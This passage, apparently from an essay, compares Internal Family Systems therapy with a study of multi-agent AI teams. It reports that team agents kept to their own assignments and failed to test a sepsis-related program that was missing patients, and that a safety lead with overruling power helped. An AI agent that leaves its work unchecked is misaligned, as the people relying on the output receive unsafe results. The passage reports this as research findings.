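Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments, so they were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers had another AI model label these behaviours from the transcripts after telling it how each run turned out. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

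This resembles IFS in that open discussion did not reliably help, while putting someone in charge of the whole did. But the researchers told the safety lead what to care about and gave it the power to act, so it resembled one of Daniel's drives with the power to overrule the others more than a Self without an agenda. A "cost lead" might well have moved the team in the opposite direction.

The agents also had no conflicting goals of their own to reconcile, since all nine were working towards the same two. The trouble was mostly that nobody checked the result. Srinivasan and colleagues could call the safer result better because they had chosen the single agent's behaviour as their standard, but Daniel has no such standard for weighing his father against the hospital.

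The comparison may be more useful for a smaller point, that an arbiter who waits for complaints can't act on a problem nobody has noticed. In another arrangement, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who then decided what to do, but this did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Similarly, hearing every part fairly won't protect Ruth's friendships with her colleagues if no part mentions them.
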